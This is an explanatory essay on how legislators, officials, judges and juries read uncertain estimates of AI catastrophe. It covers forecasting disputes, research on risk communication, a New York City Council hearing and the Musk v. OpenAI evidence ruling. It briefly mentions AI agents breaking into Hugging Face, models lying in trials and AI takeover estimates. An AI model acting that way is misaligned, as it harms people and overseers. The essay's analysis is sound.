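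Pooling forecasts often makes them more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) found that the median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical participant's on the tournament questions that had come due. But pooling works by cancelling errors in opposite directions, and on AI both experts and superforecasters had mostly erred in the same direction, by expecting too little progress.

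A legislator who sees only "12.6%" or "1.8%" cannot tell that hardly anyone may believe that figure. One more line would be enough to explain that a group chosen for being skeptical of the risk put it at 0.1%, a group chosen for being concerned about it put it at 25%, and two months of debate barely changed either estimate.

### Whether such numbers belong in policy at all

Geoffrey Hinton has repeatedly put the risk at 10%, but he told the BBC that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) quotes this remark and doubts that exchanging such figures is a good way to start a conversation about regulation.

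Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, make the fullest case against using these estimates in policy. They start from the premise that when a state restricts people's freedom, it owes them reasons they could accept. A ban on releasing open AI models, for example, would hurt companies and users who benefit from them. If a probability is the reason for the ban, someone must be able to justify that probability.

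They see only three ways to do that. Insurers use past cases, but no past event resembles extinction by AI closely enough. Astronomers use physics and observations of thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate how often large ones occur, but nobody has a comparable theory of how people might lose control of AI. The third is the forecaster's judgement, which outsiders could trust if the forecaster had a good record.

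Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's track record cannot show skill at judging very rare events. In their example, one forecaster always reports the true probability, and a second does the same but never goes below 1%, so the second would report a one-in-a-million risk as one in a hundred. It would take around a hundred million scored forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score better under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another.

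This calculation matters less for the dispute between 0.1% and 25%. If 20 comparable, independent events each had a 25% chance of happening, the probability that none would happen would be only 0.3%, so even a short record could distinguish the two forecasts. But there are no 20 comparable events, and most of the dispute comes from this lack of relevant past cases.

A project that Harford describes, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, tries to get around this. It has AI systems forecast AI-caused losses of many sizes, from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. The smaller losses will be common enough to check the forecasts against, and might reveal something about the larger ones, as small asteroids do about large asteroids. But a failed power grid that kills a thousand people may have little in common with a superintelligent system that escapes human control.

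Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that officials understand the numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower. They think experts turn vague fears into numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague feelings. They want governments to adopt policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development.

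Critics reply that decisions imply probabilities anyway. Suppose a rule would cost $10 billion and certainly prevent a disaster costing $1 trillion. A legislator who considers only the money and votes no is acting as if the chance of disaster were below 1%. Calling the risk "negligible" only hides that judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves forecast that restricting AI development is "likely to increase" the risk of extinction, although they leave the argument to a later essay.

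The critics are right that words don't remove the guesswork, but a legislator can vote against a rule without believing the risk is low, just as a juror can acquit without thinking the defendant is probably innocent. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom. *Big bang, low bar* comes close to reversing that burden, arguing that the bar for taking such a grave danger seriously should be low. They disagree about values, so a better forecast would not end the disagreement.

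The experts' disagreement may also matter less than it appears. One of FRI's sceptics wrote that policy should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying is 1% or 25%, since both are "too damn high".

### Asking separately about the evidence for and against

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, agrees that a single probability suits this subject badly, but thinks experts can still give useful numbers. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that a probability mixes randomness with ignorance. Imagine a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Three similar questions about the next roll have different answers:

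| Question | Lohn's term | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How far does the evidence support a star? | Belief | 1/6 (one side certainly has a star) |
| How likely is a star? | Probability | 1/3 (one of the three sides seen has a star) |
| How far does the evidence leave a star possible? | Plausibility | 4/6 (only two sides are certainly blank) |

The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from the three unseen sides. Looking at them would close the gap, but the roll would still be random.

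For an AI catastrophe, Lohn would have each expert divide 100% between certainty that it will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. Belief is the share for "will happen", and Plausibility is everything except the share for "will not". To get a probability, Lohn leaves out the ignorance and divides "will happen" by the sum of the two certainties. Two experts who both say 25% can then mean very different things:

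| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Certain it will happen (Belief) | 25% | 0.1% |
| Certain it will not | 75% | 0.3% |
| Ignorance | 0% | 99.6% |
| Probability | 25% | 25% |
| Plausibility | 25% | 99.7% |

Expert A claims to know everything relevant, but B has almost no evidence either way, so new research could change B's figure a great deal. B's 25% also depends heavily on Lohn's formula, since splitting the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes would give 49.9%.

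Lohn shows that FRI's two groups could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, and still arrive at estimates of 0.1% and 25%. The sceptics would need to have a strong case against catastrophe (49.95%) and the concerned group would need to have almost none (0.15%). This is only a mathematical possibility, and Lohn thinks the groups' stated arguments point to different levels of Belief.

The method runs into trouble when an analyst combines experts. Lohn takes two who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. The result depends on what the other 85% and 80% mean, and on the rule for handling contradictions:

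| Meaning of the remainder | Rule | Combined Belief | Combined Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

If the remaining 85% of one expert's weight and 80% of the other's represent ignorance, nothing counts against catastrophe, and Belief is 1 − (0.85 × 0.8), or 32%. If they represent certainty that there will be no catastrophe, the weight on which the experts agree is 3% for catastrophe (0.15 × 0.2) and 68% for safety (0.85 × 0.8), and they contradict each other on the other 29%. Dempster's rule discards the contradictions and rescales the rest, which gives a Belief of about 4% (3 ÷ 71), while Yager's rule counts the contradictions as ignorance. Lohn concedes that no rule is always best and that some results are strange.

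The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh gave a famous example in which Dempster's rule produces a strange result. One doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour 1%. Another is 99% sure of concussion and also gives a tumour 1%. The rule makes the tumour certain, because it is the only diagnosis that neither doctor has ruled out. Defenders of the rule blame the doctors for ruling out each other's diagnosis. If each doctor moves one percentage point from the favoured diagnosis to "don't know", the combined figure for a tumour drops from 100% to 1.5%. But a method whose result changes so much with one percentage point is hard to recommend for experts who are guessing.

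Judea Pearl, another computer scientist, objected that Belief measures the probability that the evidence proves a claim, when a decision-maker needs to know the probability that the claim is true. But he granted, in a passage Lohn quotes, that the two measures offer "a rich language for describing the evidence gathered".

Lay readers may not understand those terms as Lohn intends. Lohn considers it an advantage that "belief" and "plausibility" are everyday words, but the bite-mark analysts' "match" was an everyday word too. In ordinary English, a plausible story is one that sounds likely. A senator who hears that extinction is "99.7% plausible" could easily mistake an admission of ignorance for a prediction, and an opponent could quote the same expert's Belief of 0.1% as reassurance.

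Lohn cites no test of these terms on lay readers. In a related experiment published in 2007, Shawn Curley asked people how far the evidence in an invented legal case justified suspecting various people. They answered using belief functions, the mathematics behind Lohn's proposal. Participants distinguished the weight of the evidence from how likely they thought each suspect was to be guilty. When pieces of evidence conflicted, most still saw support for suspecting the people implicated, but a minority withdrew that support and became undecided. The participants made these judgements themselves, which is a different task from understanding an expert's.

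Lohn advises legislators to keep asking for the probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. They can do this without the arithmetic. Expert B would have to answer "very weak" to both questions, and the committee would learn that the 25% estimate had little evidence behind it.

### How people combine experts

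Legislators and jurors who hear several experts have to combine their estimates. In 2022, Robert Mislavsky and Celia Gaertig published experiments with more than 7,000 participants on how people do this. When two advisers each gave a 60% chance, people tended to average the figures and stay near 60%. When both advisers said "likely", people more often concluded that the event was "very likely".

When two analysts each put a risk at 60%, whether the combined estimate should be higher depends on their evidence. If both read the same computer logs, the second estimate adds little. If they began at even odds and examined separate evidence, Bayes' rule multiplies odds of 3 to 2 by 3 to 2, which gives 9 to 4, or 69%. People's conclusions are distorted because they combine the same opinions differently depending on whether they hear numbers or words. AI experts often rely on the same few tests,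 so a committee that hears three experts call a danger "likely" will probably become too sure of it. A chair could ask each witness what evidence they used that the others did not.

When experts disagree, a briefing can give a single range or show the conflict. The psychologist Michael Smithson found in 1999 that people generally preferred sources who made vague claims that agreed to sources who made precise claims that conflicted, and considered the conflicting sources less credible. Guo and colleagues similarly found that reports of scientific disagreement slightly reduce credibility.

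Disagreement between experts affects professionals too. In a survey that Laure Cabantous published in 2007, 78 French actuaries set higher insurance premiums when the probability of a loss was uncertain than when it was known, and higher still when the uncertainty came from experts who disagreed. A 2011 study of American insurers found the same pattern for floods and hurricanes, but for house fires the insurers charged less when experts disagreed than when they agreed on a range. An AI catastrophe has more in common with a hurricane than with a house fire, so open disagreement might make officials more cautious than an agreed range would. But officials could equally take the disagreement as a reason to ignore both experts, which an insurer quoting a price can't do.

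Nathan Dieckmann and colleagues reported in 2017 that people who see a range alone tend to think the values that suit their existing views are more probable, and that showing how probability is spread across the range reduces this tendency. A worried senator and a sceptical one could each take "between 0.1% and 25%" as confirming their view. The range also suggests a continuous spread of opinion, although FRI had recruited two opposing groups. A chart with one dot for each of the 22 forecasters would show how their opinions were distributed.

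## What legislators do with uncertain estimates

Researchers have tested thousands of mock jurors but few legislators. Morrison and colleagues found 17 papers just on how lay people understand likelihood ratios. The research on elected politicians consists of a few surveys and experiments, mostly with local councillors in Europe and on subjects such as schools and care for the elderly. Nobody seems to have run an experiment in which legislators read a forecast of AI risk.

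### Probability questions for British MPs

In the winter of 2021–22, a polling company working for the Royal Statistical Society asked 101 British MPs for the probability of two heads from two tosses of a fair coin. Masters reports in *Behind the numbers* that 52% correctly answered 25%, compared with 40% of 97 MPs in 2011. Chance alone could account for the difference. The 2011 interviews were also face to face, whereas the later survey was online, so MPs could have looked up the answer or passed the form to an assistant.

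The public did worse. The Royal Statistical Society's *Heads or tails?* reports that only one in four of 2,001 UK adults correctly put the chance of two heads in two coin tosses at 25%, and two in five chose 50%. Wilson and colleagues suggested comparing a 25% risk with the chance of two heads, but people who think that chance is 50% would take the risk to be twice as high as intended.

The MPs found another question much harder. They were told that a test for a virus gives a positive result to 1 in 1,000 people who don't have the virus, and asked how likely someone with a positive result is to have it. The correct answer, chosen by 16% of MPs, was that there is not enough information. If the test never misses an infection, the probability is about 50% when 1 person in 1,000 has the virus and 98% when 1 in 20 does.

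That result may make MPs look worse than they are. Covid was common in Britain that winter, so an MP who chose 99% may have assumed a realistic infection rate and reasoned well. An MP would have no such rate for hidden misbehaviour in AI models.

### Officials and the uncertainty around a result

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, tested 400 people connected with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were government officials, and the rest were researchers and staff of aid organisations. Participants spread 100% across a range of possible effects to show how much they thought a programme would raise school enrolment. They then saw invented study results, some with a narrow confidence interval (the range that allows for chance) and some with a wide one, and estimated again.

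Participants changed their estimates more when results were better than expected than when they were worse. They also seemed to pay too little attention to the width of the interval, although this was clear in only one of three comparisons. Vivalt and Coville simulated a typical participant reading six studies. The simulated participant expected enrolment to rise by 4.5 percentage points, compared with 4.1 under Bayes' rule, and gave a range for the true effect that was 31% too narrow.

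Officials knew less about the programmes than researchers did, but they started with higher expectations and were more confident in them. Their reactions to the results were not detectably more biased than researchers' reactions.

Uncertainty did affect what participants wanted to do. In another part of the study, 308 people divided money between cash payments to families, school meals and further research, knowing that the researchers would carry out one participant's choice. Those who saw wide intervals for cash payments allocated 8.4 percentage points less of the money to those payments and 5.7 points more to research. *Can Politicians Discriminate Between Good and Bad Evidence?* likewise found that 3,500 mayors and councillors in six Western democracies had only basic statistical literacy but treated imprecise estimates as less informative. Officials therefore seem to notice uncertainty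 but may not allow for enough of it.

Vivalt and Coville's participants updated their beliefs more in line with Bayes' rule when they saw the sample size instead of the equivalent confidence interval. An AI tester might therefore do better to tell a committee that a model lied in "6 of 200 trials" than to say "3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.1% to 6.4%". This doesn't help with a forecast of extinction, which has no sample size. Explaining where the forecast came from might help, since Nakajima found that research results had a large, lasting effect on education policymakers only when they came with a short explanation of how researchers had produced the evidence.

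### Numbers and words in national security

*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested the common objection that giving officials numbers makes guesses look scientific and encourages rash action. Military officers and civilian officials read invented proposals, such as a raid to rescue hostages. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the target, and others that there was a 65% chance. Participants then rated their support for acting and their support for waiting for more information, each on a seven-point scale.

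Among 208 officials who read three proposals each, numbers made no clear difference to overall support for acting. A second group of 199 read only the hostage proposal:

| Average rating out of 7 | Words | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the raid | 5.33 | 4.52 |
| Support for waiting | 3.14 | 4.11 |

The officials were more cautious when given numbers, which is the opposite of what the objection predicts. They may simply have taken "likely" to mean more than 65%. The intelligence agencies use the word for probabilities as high as 80%, and someone who reads it as 75% has good reason to support the raid more strongly than someone who reads it as 65%.

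It is unclear what "more cautious" would mean for AI. A more cautious legislator might be less willing to pass a moratorium, or less willing to let a company release its next model. The experiment had only one risky action, but passing a moratorium and allowing a release both carry risks.

However, when the officials estimated probabilities themselves, they expressed more unjustified certainty with numbers than with words. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, found severe overconfidence among 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 countries, whether they answered in numbers or words. Statements they considered 90% likely to be true were true only 58% of the time. Two minutes of training significantly reduced this overconfidence.

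Overconfident officials can also give other people's evidence the right weight and still end up far too confident. Suppose an official is 90% sure that an AI system is safe, when the available evidence justifies only 58%. A test then gives a result that is five times as likely if the system is unsafe as if it is safe. The official should now put the chance that the system is safe at 64%, but someone who had started at 58% would put it at 22%.

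### Evidence that contradicts a politician's views

In 2014, researchers in Denmark asked city councillors to compare parents' satisfaction with two schools. The councillors saw how many parents were satisfied and dissatisfied with each school, and had to work out the satisfaction rates, which were 84% and 75%. When the schools were called A and B, about three-quarters of councillors correctly identified the one with the higher rate.

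Other councillors saw the same figures for a "public" and a "private" school. Danish politicians disagree strongly about whether private companies should provide public services. In this experiment and a similar one about road maintenance, 84–98% of councillors answered correctly when the figures fully suited their views, but only 38–61% did when the figures most contradicted them. Members of the public showed a similar but slightly weaker pattern.

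More evidence did not help in a third experiment, on rehabilitation after injuries. Some councillors saw one comparison and others saw five, all favouring the same provider. When the private provider was better, the gap in correct answers between its strongest supporters and opponents grew from 28 percentage points with one comparison to 50 with five, mostly because supporters did better. The pattern was less certain when the public provider was better.

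Telling councillors that they would have to defend their answer to someone who disagreed made the bias worse. The gap between councillors who saw welcome figures and those who saw unwelcome ones was 35 points without this requirement and 54 points with it. Among the public, the gap seemed to shrink. Experienced politicians accounted for the increase among councillors, perhaps because years in office had taught them to treat a request for reasons as an invitation to argue their side.

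These results concern a dispute that has divided Danish parties for decades. Views on AI risk in the United States do not yet follow party lines as closely, and both Democrats and Republicans have called for new rules, so the bias may be weaker on this subject. The Danish results suggest that if the parties take opposing positions on AI risk, politicians will read even a simple table of test results less accurately.

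Politicians are also susceptible to framing, in which people choose differently when the same outcomes are described differently. In a 1981 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants considered a hypothetical disease that threatened 600 people. Most preferred saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the certain option was described as "400 people will die", most preferred the gamble. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2017), Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. Framing strongly affected the politicians' choices between risks, and overall they were at least as prone to common decision-making errors as other citizens.

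### How a legislature differs from a jury

A juror who remains unsure must decide against the side with the burden of proof, but legislators have no such rule. One legislator may demand strong evidence before restricting AI companies, while another demands it before letting them continue, so their votes alone cannot show whether they understood a forecast.

Judges also tell jurors which evidence to consider and what to use it for, but senators get no such instructions about a headline or a chief executive's forecast.

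Many legislators first see an estimate in a summary by their staff. Vivalt and Coville point out that senior policymakers often lack time to read research and rely on briefings from people like those in their study. Errors can build up as an estimate is passed on. Suppose an expert gives a range of 5–20% and an aide's summary narrows it by 31%, to about 7–18%. If the legislator then narrows it by the same proportion, it becomes roughly 9–16%. An aide can also correct an error, for instance by asking the expert which period a figure covers.

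Experts may also choose vaguer language when they want to persuade. In *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2025), academic researchers described findings to policymakers. Experts were 25 to 29 percentage points more likely to use words instead of numbers because of an incentive to persuade, and the words did persuade people. A legislator who hears only "a serious danger" from a campaigner, or "robust safeguards" from a company, has good reason to ask for a number.

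Parties and voters can also punish a politician for changing position. *Far-Right Politicians Select Migration Evidence Consistent with Party Priorities* gave 1,822 candidates in Austria's 2024 election good but conflicting evidence on one migration policy. Candidates from ideologically extreme parties, especially the far-right Freedom Party, tended to choose the evidence that suited their party. Such candidates may quote only one study even when they understand both well.

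A legislature can make more use of a rough estimate because it can revisit its decisions. A council can require companies to report incidents now and decide on stricter rules after a year of reports. Waiting helps less if the feared event could happen within that year and is irreversible.

### The New York City Council hearing

On 5 October 2026, the New York City Council called all 51 members to a hearing on a package of AI bills from its speaker, Julie Menin. Jacob Coxon testified voluntarily. Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June over a Pentagon contract, testified under subpoena. Gioino reports several claims about risk:

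| Speaker | Event | How likely | Period | Stated or apparent basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | Humanity loses control to AI systems | "More likely than not", on the current path | None given | Personal judgement after working at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Coxon | Human extinction as a result | "Could" happen | None given | The same |
| Turner | AI takeover | "Roughly one in three" | None given | Personal judgement |
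| Kokotajlo | AI companies wrongly think they have solved a safety problem | Unusually likely compared with other industries | None given | How companies build AI, and the Hugging Face break-in |

Coxon's statement mentions two events but gives a probability for only one. If the chance of losing control is 60% and one in ten such losses ends in extinction, the chance of extinction by this route is 6%. If nine in ten do, it is 54%. The statement is consistent with both figures, but a council member could easily remember the testimony as "extinction is more likely than not".

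Coxon and Turner may not disagree. Losing control could include a gradual dependence on AI that nobody can reverse, which some people would not call a takeover. If Coxon's estimate for a loss of control were 51% and takeovers made up two-thirds of those cases, Coxon would put the chance of a takeover at 34%, almost the same as Turner's. The two may also have had different periods in mind. A member could have settled both points by asking each witness which events the estimate covered, and by what date.

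Turner also told the council that he had sent Demis Hassabis, then the head of Google DeepMind, 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight measures, and that Google signed the Pentagon contract before two executives had finished evaluating his proposals. Emails could confirm or contradict this account, but even if they confirmed every detail, they would show little about whether the chance of a takeover is one in three.

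Fortune's summary of Gioino's article adds that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google "couldn't say how big the risk is". Their representatives may have thought any number would be meaningless, feared legal consequences or had no estimate. Anthropic's difficulty is surprising, given Amodei's 25% estimate and the "low" rating for misalignment in the company's August report. A council member could have asked Anthropic to reconcile the two. A company's failure to give an estimate is only weak evidence that the risk is high, since a company with a tiny risk and cautious lawyers might also decline to answer.

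The headline was "It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control", followed by the former insiders' warning that safety fixes may be "duct tape". It kept the original event, loss of control, instead of changing it to extinction. But it left out "I think" and "on the current path", and the second omission matters a great deal to a council deciding whether to change that path. Fortune's page title for search engines mentions only the duct tape, so a reader who found the article that way would first see a warning without a probability.

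None of the estimates measures how much the bills would reduce the risk of losing control. Suppose the package would remove one-thousandth of that risk. It would then lower the probability by about 1 in 3,000 if the risk is one in three, and by about 1 in 2,000 if it is one in two. If the package would instead remove one-hundredth of the risk, the reduction would be ten times larger in either case. The benefit therefore depends much more on how well the bills would work than on whether the risk is one in three or one in two.

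### Congress after the September warnings

Members of Congress responded within days to Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate. Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, said Washington "needs to wake up and take this seriously". Among Republicans, Senator Ted Cruz pointed to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks", and Representative Anna Paulina Luna called for a special session on AI. President Donald Trump said he had no such concerns.

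None of those reported reactions includes Hubinger's 10% or the ten-year period. Kelly could have said the same about a risk of 1% or 50%. The first sentence of the Reuters article also replaces both researchers' periods with the "not-too-distant future", although the article later quotes them in full. Members who read only the beginning would have learned that researchers feared extinction but not how likely they thought it was.

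Other warnings that week were vague to begin with. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Chivers (2026) quotes him under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. The event Christiano describes is fairly specific, but "meaningful" and "very near term" leave its probability and the period open.

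The timing suggests that the warnings prompted at least some of the reactions, but it does not show that a numerical estimate did. Members heard Hubinger's number at almost the same time as Coxon's warning, which included no number. The OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face was also still in the news. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders had planned an hour-long briefing for 16 September about that incident and the wider dangers. The planned speakers were Hinton, the physicist and AI safety campaigner Max Tegmark, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the break-in. No one from a leading AI company was on the list. A senator who became worried that week might have been reacting to the break-in, the resignation, the experts' reputations or the 10% estimate.

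Public statements also cannot show whether members understood the estimate. Kelly and Trump may have understood Hubinger the same way and disagreed about whether to believe him, or either may have seen only a headline. To find out, someone would have to ask them what Hubinger had said would happen, how likely he thought it was and over what period.

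## How judges decide whether a jury hears a risk estimate

Senators and council members can listen to anyone they invite, but a jury hears an expert only if the judge allows it. A judge can keep an extinction forecast from the jury however carefully the expert words it. The judge in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI did so in spring 2026, but never ruled on whether such forecasts can be reliable.

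### Rule 702 and the Daubert questions

The modern US test comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, a case brought by two families who blamed a morning-sickness drug for their sons' birth defects. Many courts had asked only whether specialists generally accepted an expert's method. In 1993 the Supreme Court told federal judges to examine the method themselves, and suggested some questions:

- Can anyone test the theory or technique, and has anyone done so?
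- Have other scientists reviewed and published it?
- What is its "known or potential rate of error", and do any standards control its use?
- Do specialists generally accept it?

Lawyers often call the first question falsifiability. A claim is falsifiable if some observation could show it to be wrong.

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, the party calling an expert must show that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case. Since 2023 the rule has stated that the judge must find it more likely than not that each requirement is met. According to *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), many courts had been treating these requirements as questions about the weight of the evidence, which the jury decides.

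The "more likely than not" standard applies here to the expert's method rather than the predicted event, so a judge can admit a forecast of a 1% chance and exclude one of a 90% chance.

### The error rate of a test and of a forecast

The question about error suits a test that someone has run many times, but even then, which error rate matters depends on how a party uses the result. Suppose an AI test missed 40% of deceptive conversations and wrongly flagged 2% of honest ones. If a plaintiff uses a flag to show that a model deceived someone, the judge should ask mainly about the 2%. If the company uses the lack of a flag to show that its model is honest, the 40% matters more.

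A single forecast has no error rate, because a 25% chance is compatible with the event happening or not. The nearest equivalent is the forecaster's calibration, which nobody can check for forecasts of human extinction.

This doesn't automatically exclude extinction forecasts. The Supreme Court described its questions as flexible, and said in 1999 that judges may set aside any that don't suit the kind of expertise involved. But it also said in 1997 that judges need not admit an opinion if only the expert's word connects it to the data. An AI risk forecast therefore has a better chance of being admitted if the judge can follow the steps from the data to the estimate. For example, an expert who uses the method of Murray and colleagues can state the number of attempted attacks, their chance of success and the damage from each, and the other side can challenge each figure.

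### Relevance and unfair prejudice

A reliable forecast may still be irrelevant to the trial. Under Rule 401, evidence is relevant if it makes some fact that matters to the case more or less probable, so its likelihood ratio must differ from 1. The log pattern in the deleted-records case has a ratio of 6, so it is relevant. A forecast that AI will kill everyone by 2100 would be just as probable whether an AI agent or an employee had deleted the records, so its ratio on that question is 1.

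Rule 403 lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice or of confusing the jury substantially outweighs its value. The prejudice has to be unfair because all good evidence hurts one side. For example, the rule is meant to prevent a juror from finding against an AI company because the forecast was frightening rather than because of anything the company did.

A headline that a judge "threw out" an AI expert could describe a ruling on any of these grounds. Only a ruling on the method helps a legislator much in deciding whether to believe the same expert at a hearing.

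### What judges understand about error

In 2001 Sophia Gatowski and colleagues published a survey of 400 American state trial judges. Most thought the Daubert questions useful, but when interviewers asked how they would apply them, only 5% showed a clear understanding of falsifiability and 4% of error rates. Many more understood peer review (71%) and general acceptance (82%), which depend on what other scientists think and require less knowledge of how a method works.

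An experiment with 144 Florida judges supports the same conclusion. In 2000, Margaret Bull Kovera and Bradley McAuliff gave the judges a description of a psychological study and varied the study's quality. The judges were no more willing to admit the sound version than versions with serious flaws, such as a missing control group.

Judges may also not know when they need help. In a 2012 study, Jan de Keijser and Henk Elffers gave invented forensic reports to Dutch judges and defence lawyers. Many misread the likelihood ratios but rated their own understanding highly. A federal judge can appoint an independent expert to explain a difficult method, but a judge who is confident in a misreading will see no reason to.

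For a 2014 article, John Meixner and Shari Diamond read 208 federal district court rulings and found that judges paid considerably more attention to error than the surveys suggest. They looked for any discussion of how an expert's method could produce a wrong answer, as well as for the term "error rate". A judge who cannot define the term for an interviewer may still recognize that a sample was too small.

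The two kinds of research aren't directly comparable. The judges Gatowski surveyed sat in state courts and answered alone, while federal judges write their rulings with help from law clerks and after reading both sides' arguments. If those arguments explain the difference, judges will examine an AI company's test properly only when the other side can afford someone to criticise it.

In a more recent national survey, published in 2021, Brandon Garrett and colleagues asked 164 judges from 39 states about their training in forensic science and their views of its reliability. Many wanted more training, which is mildly encouraging after the Dutch result, but the survey relied on judges' own assessments of their knowledge and did not test it. None of these studies used evidence about AI.

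### Proposed Rule 707 and the new reference manual

The federal judiciary has considered a special rule for AI-generated evidence. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the requirements of Rule 702 when a party offers an AI system's output without an expert witness, if the same conclusion would count as expert testimony coming from a person. For example, it would apply if a plaintiff gave the jury an AI system's analysis of the deleted records, or a risk forecast from a project like the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, with no expert to explain it. It would not affect forecasters like Kokotajlo, whom Rule 702 already covers.

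The rule is not in force and may never be. The committee of judges and lawyers that drafts evidence rules published it for comment in August 2025. On 7 May 2026 the committee revised it but decided not to advance it for now. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that no version could take effect for more than three years. The committee then scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule is needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. By November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

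The revised draft still shows what careful judges want to know. Furman reports that the committee, in its accompanying note, advises judges to ask whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, and whether evaluators independent of the developer have had access to it. Under the draft, judges would normally exclude a system's answer when nobody can explain how the system reached it, unless the party offering the answer has an expert describe the system's training and shows, for instance through validation studies, that the system seldom makes mistakes. An AI system that sorts computer logs could meet that standard, but one that forecasts human extinction could not, because there are no past cases to validate it against.

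The Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research and education agency, also gives judges the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, whose new fourth edition is the first to include a chapter on AI. In that chapter, *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence*, Baker and Hobart (2025) write that judges need not become programmers but must "know good questions to ask". They want a judge to establish what a system was designed for, whether the court is using it for that purpose, and whether the people deciding the facts understand its limitations.

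Baker and Hobart are mainly concerned with AI that produces evidence or features in a dispute, such as facial recognition, but their first question also applies to risk estimates. Developers often build a benchmark to compare models, and an expert who presents the score as a measure of danger is using it for a different purpose.

### The ruling on Stuart Russell

Musk accused OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of breaking a promise to run OpenAI as a charity for the public good. Musk's lawyers wanted the jury to hear from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who has studied AI for nearly fifty years. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), dated 25 March, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled on Russell's four opinions:

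| Russell's opinion | Ruling |
|---|---|
| AI is a powerful and transformative technology | Admitted |
| Without more work on understanding and controlling it, AI poses substantial risks | Admitted |
| Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue human-level AI despite the risks | Admitted |
| If people do not adequately address the risks, they could become catastrophic | Excluded |

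OpenAI objected that the third opinion rested only on Russell's "say-so". Judge Gonzalez Rogers disagreed, citing Russell's long experience and evidence of huge private investment in AI. She did not ask for an error rate, so experience can be enough for some opinions about AI.

OpenAI objected to the numbers in the fourth opinion. Local News Matters reports that at a hearing on 13 March, OpenAI's lawyer said Russell had found a 1–3% risk each year, over ten years, that human-level AI would threaten humanity's existence. (At a constant rate, this comes to between 10% and 26% over the decade.) The lawyer argued that the estimate had no scientific basis and might make jurors worry about themselves and their families. Musk's lawyers put forward no figure of their own. They said they were citing industry leaders' estimates only to show that a risk existed, and confirmed that Russell did not adopt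 the probabilities in the report.

That concession settled the first point. An expert may use other people's statements to form an opinion but may not simply repeat them to the jury, because the other side cannot question the people who made them. Gonzalez Rogers also excluded the opinion under Rule 403 "to the extent it relies on unsupported assertions of such probabilities".

OpenAI had also called the fourth opinion "speculative and unreliable". Gonzalez Rogers did not adopt that argument, and "unsupported" refers to figures that Russell had quoted without analysing. If Russell had presented a personal estimate and the reasoning behind it, the judge would have had to decide whether his method met Rule 702, which remains an open question.

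Judge Gonzalez Rogers gave the better-known reason on 30 April, after the trial had begun. Before the jurors came in, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo argued again that they should hear about extinction. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she replied, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). She added that a federal court might hold such a trial one day. This reason concerns the scope of the case, since whether OpenAI broke a promise to Musk does not depend on whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 25%.

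NTD also quotes the judge as saying that Russell could testify to "the risks I've found credible". The judge probably meant the opinions that the March order had already admitted, though the phrase sounds more like a judgment about the science.

Jurors still heard about extinction. Musk, explaining why he had helped to found OpenAI, testified that AI "could also kill everyone". Russell testified on 4 May about discrimination, job losses, misinformation and chatbot users who develop psychosis, according to *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). The jury therefore heard the most alarming claim from the plaintiff, without a probability, while the expert who could have answered questions about it was not allowed to discuss it. Excluding the forecast may still have been right, but it left jurors to estimate the probability themselves.

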